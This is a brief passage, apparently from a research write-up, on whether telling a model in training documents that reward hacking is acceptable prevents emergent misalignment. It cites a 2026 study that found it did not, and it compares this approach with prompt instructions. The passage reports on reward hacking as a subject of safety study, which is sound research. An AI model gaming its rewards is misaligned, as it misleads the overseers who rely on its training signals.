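Giving the model permission to hack earlier, in training documents instead of the prompt, has not worked as well. Khursheed and colleagues cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. The documents may have changed what the model would say about hacking without making it expect to hack, which would leave the error as large as before. The trainer also can't remove the documents after training, as they could an instruction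 in the prompt.
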